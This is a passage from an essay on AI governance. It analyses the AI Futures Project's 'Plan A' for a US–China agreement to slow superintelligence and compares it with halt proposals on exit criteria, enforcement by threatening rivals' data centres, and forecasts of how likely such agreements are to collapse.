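### Plan A and progress in stages

Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting" (stopping further progress) from "green-lighting" (approving the next step once it is safe enough). A halt with no exit plan provides only red-lighting. Carlsmith prefers standards for each new level of AI, with a realistic way to meet them. Governments might have to adjust these standards if secret projects were catching up, because refusing a fairly safe project could then let a more dangerous one reach the next level first.

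In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario in which the US and Chinese governments follow a joint plan, called Plan A, to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The team recommends this course but doesn't predict it. Co-author Thomas Larsen says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

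Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for the plan, describes its main stages in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

1. In the late 2020s, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They also trace about 98.5% of existing ones and move them to data centres that both can inspect.
2. In the early 2030s, companies train more capable models under a ceiling that both governments raise at the same time.
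3. In the mid-2030s, they pause when AI reaches about the level of the best human experts. Large numbers of these systems then work on alignment inside heavily guarded data centres.
4. Around 2040, once people are very confident that the systems are aligned, they give AI the final say over a few dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows.

According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the plan's first stage also includes a temporary stop to all new training while the governments negotiate.

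Plan A moves quickly afterwards because the team behind it doesn't expect the agreement to last. Alexander cites the nuclear deal with Iran, which lasted barely two years, and the START treaties, which lasted a few decades. He also reports the team's estimate that a secret Chinese project using the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The team aims to finish the alignment research before the agreement fails or a secret project succeeds.

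It would also give the public something to gain from waiting. In the scenario, AI cures diseases and pays for a growing "citizen's dividend" during the 2030s. If that happened, voters would have less reason to lose patience than under a halt that withheld new systems for decades. But the prediction of these benefits relies on very optimistic economic forecasts.

Plan A avoids the problem of leaked secrets by requiring companies to share their algorithms, though not their trained models. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this would help China catch up, which would make the deal hard for the US government to accept. The Chinese government might be just as unwilling to accept a deal that preserved a decisive American lead.

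Plan A has more stages than MIRI's draft, but its exit criteria aren't much more precise. If one country dislikes another's research, Plan A proposes that "we'll talk about it and perhaps agree to ban it". It also gives no agreed measure of how confident countries must be to move to the last stage. Lifland, also of the AI Futures Project, accepts that governments can't avoid disputed judgement calls when deciding whether to block a model, because the science of measuring risk is still poor. For now, he would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research than make each step depend on a safety case.

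| Proposal | AI development in the meantime | What loosens the limits | If the US and China disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Halted | Consensus of the Executive Council | Limits stay |
| Finke's recommendation | Allowed below a compute cap | Conditions that members accept | Agreement ends after five years |
| Plan A | Allowed under a rising ceiling, with pauses | Both governments raise the ceiling | Ceiling presumably stays |

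The AI Futures Project says people should prefer a halt to Plan A if they think an agreement is likely to last and that more capable AI would either do little for safety research or be too dangerous to build. They should prefer Plan A if they think an agreement is unlikely to last and that more capable AI would be both safe and helpful for that research.

### Power to stop each other's data centres

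Exit rules would matter more if a government could stop a rival that ignored them. Finke mentions proposals in which members hold digital keys to each other's AI infrastructure. Any member could then stop development by withholding its key, so each would need the others' continuing consent to move to the next step. But this would also let one hostile or badly governed country stop everyone else.

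Plan A relies on physical threats instead. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and America would build its own in Mongolia. If the agreement collapsed, each country could try to seize the other's chips, and the owner would destroy them first. Carlsmith also suggests countries might deliberately put approved data centres where rivals could attack them.

This could make leaving much less rewarding, because a country that left would lose many of its best chips. Friedman argues that it could also encourage a country to strike first in a crisis, or destroy its chips because of a false alarm. Canada and Mongolia also might not want to take part.

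If the threat failed, Plan A could leave the world worse off than a halt. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson points out that companies and countries would gather more computing power and better software throughout the 2030s. A single project that broke the rules might then reach superintelligence within a week, and others might race first because they feared that. A halt that also limited chips would leave less to race with, though it would give researchers fewer capable models to study.

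### Forecasts and war games

According to Friedman, the AI Futures Project estimates that the Plan A agreement has about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (Mowshowitz, 2026), citing the project's modelling, put the chance at about 50% by 2040. The commenter gave a secret project only about a 10% chance of building AI that could outperform top human experts by then without being detected. On these figures, politics is a bigger threat to the agreement than successful cheating.

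A 48% risk over ten years works out at about 6.3% a year. At that rate, the agreement would have a 14% chance of lasting thirty years intact. One of Plan A's authors personally estimates a 35–40% risk in the first five years alone, or roughly 8–10% a year. Together, the estimates suggest that the early years would be the most dangerous, as Patashnik's work on American reforms would predict. They fit less well with the game-theory models, in which the temptation to break an agreement keeps growing.

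The project doesn't seem to have published a similar percentage for a full halt. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the project's view that even a well-implemented halt "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". The project team prefers Plan A partly because it distrusts long agreements, so its forecasts are not independent support for the plan. The team also gives Plan A only a 3–15% chance of happening.

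War games provide even less detail. A supporter of Plan A reports taking part in a number of exercises on this kind of agreement and says it often broke down. There seems to be no published account of how many exercises there were, how long the agreements lasted or what ended them.

In August 2025, Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) showed a 17% chance that both countries would belong to a treaty controlling or monitoring AI development by 2030, and 42% by 2040. Such a treaty could be far weaker than a halt, and the question doesn't cover how long a treaty would last. No published forecast or exercise seems to compare the same halt with and without exit rules.
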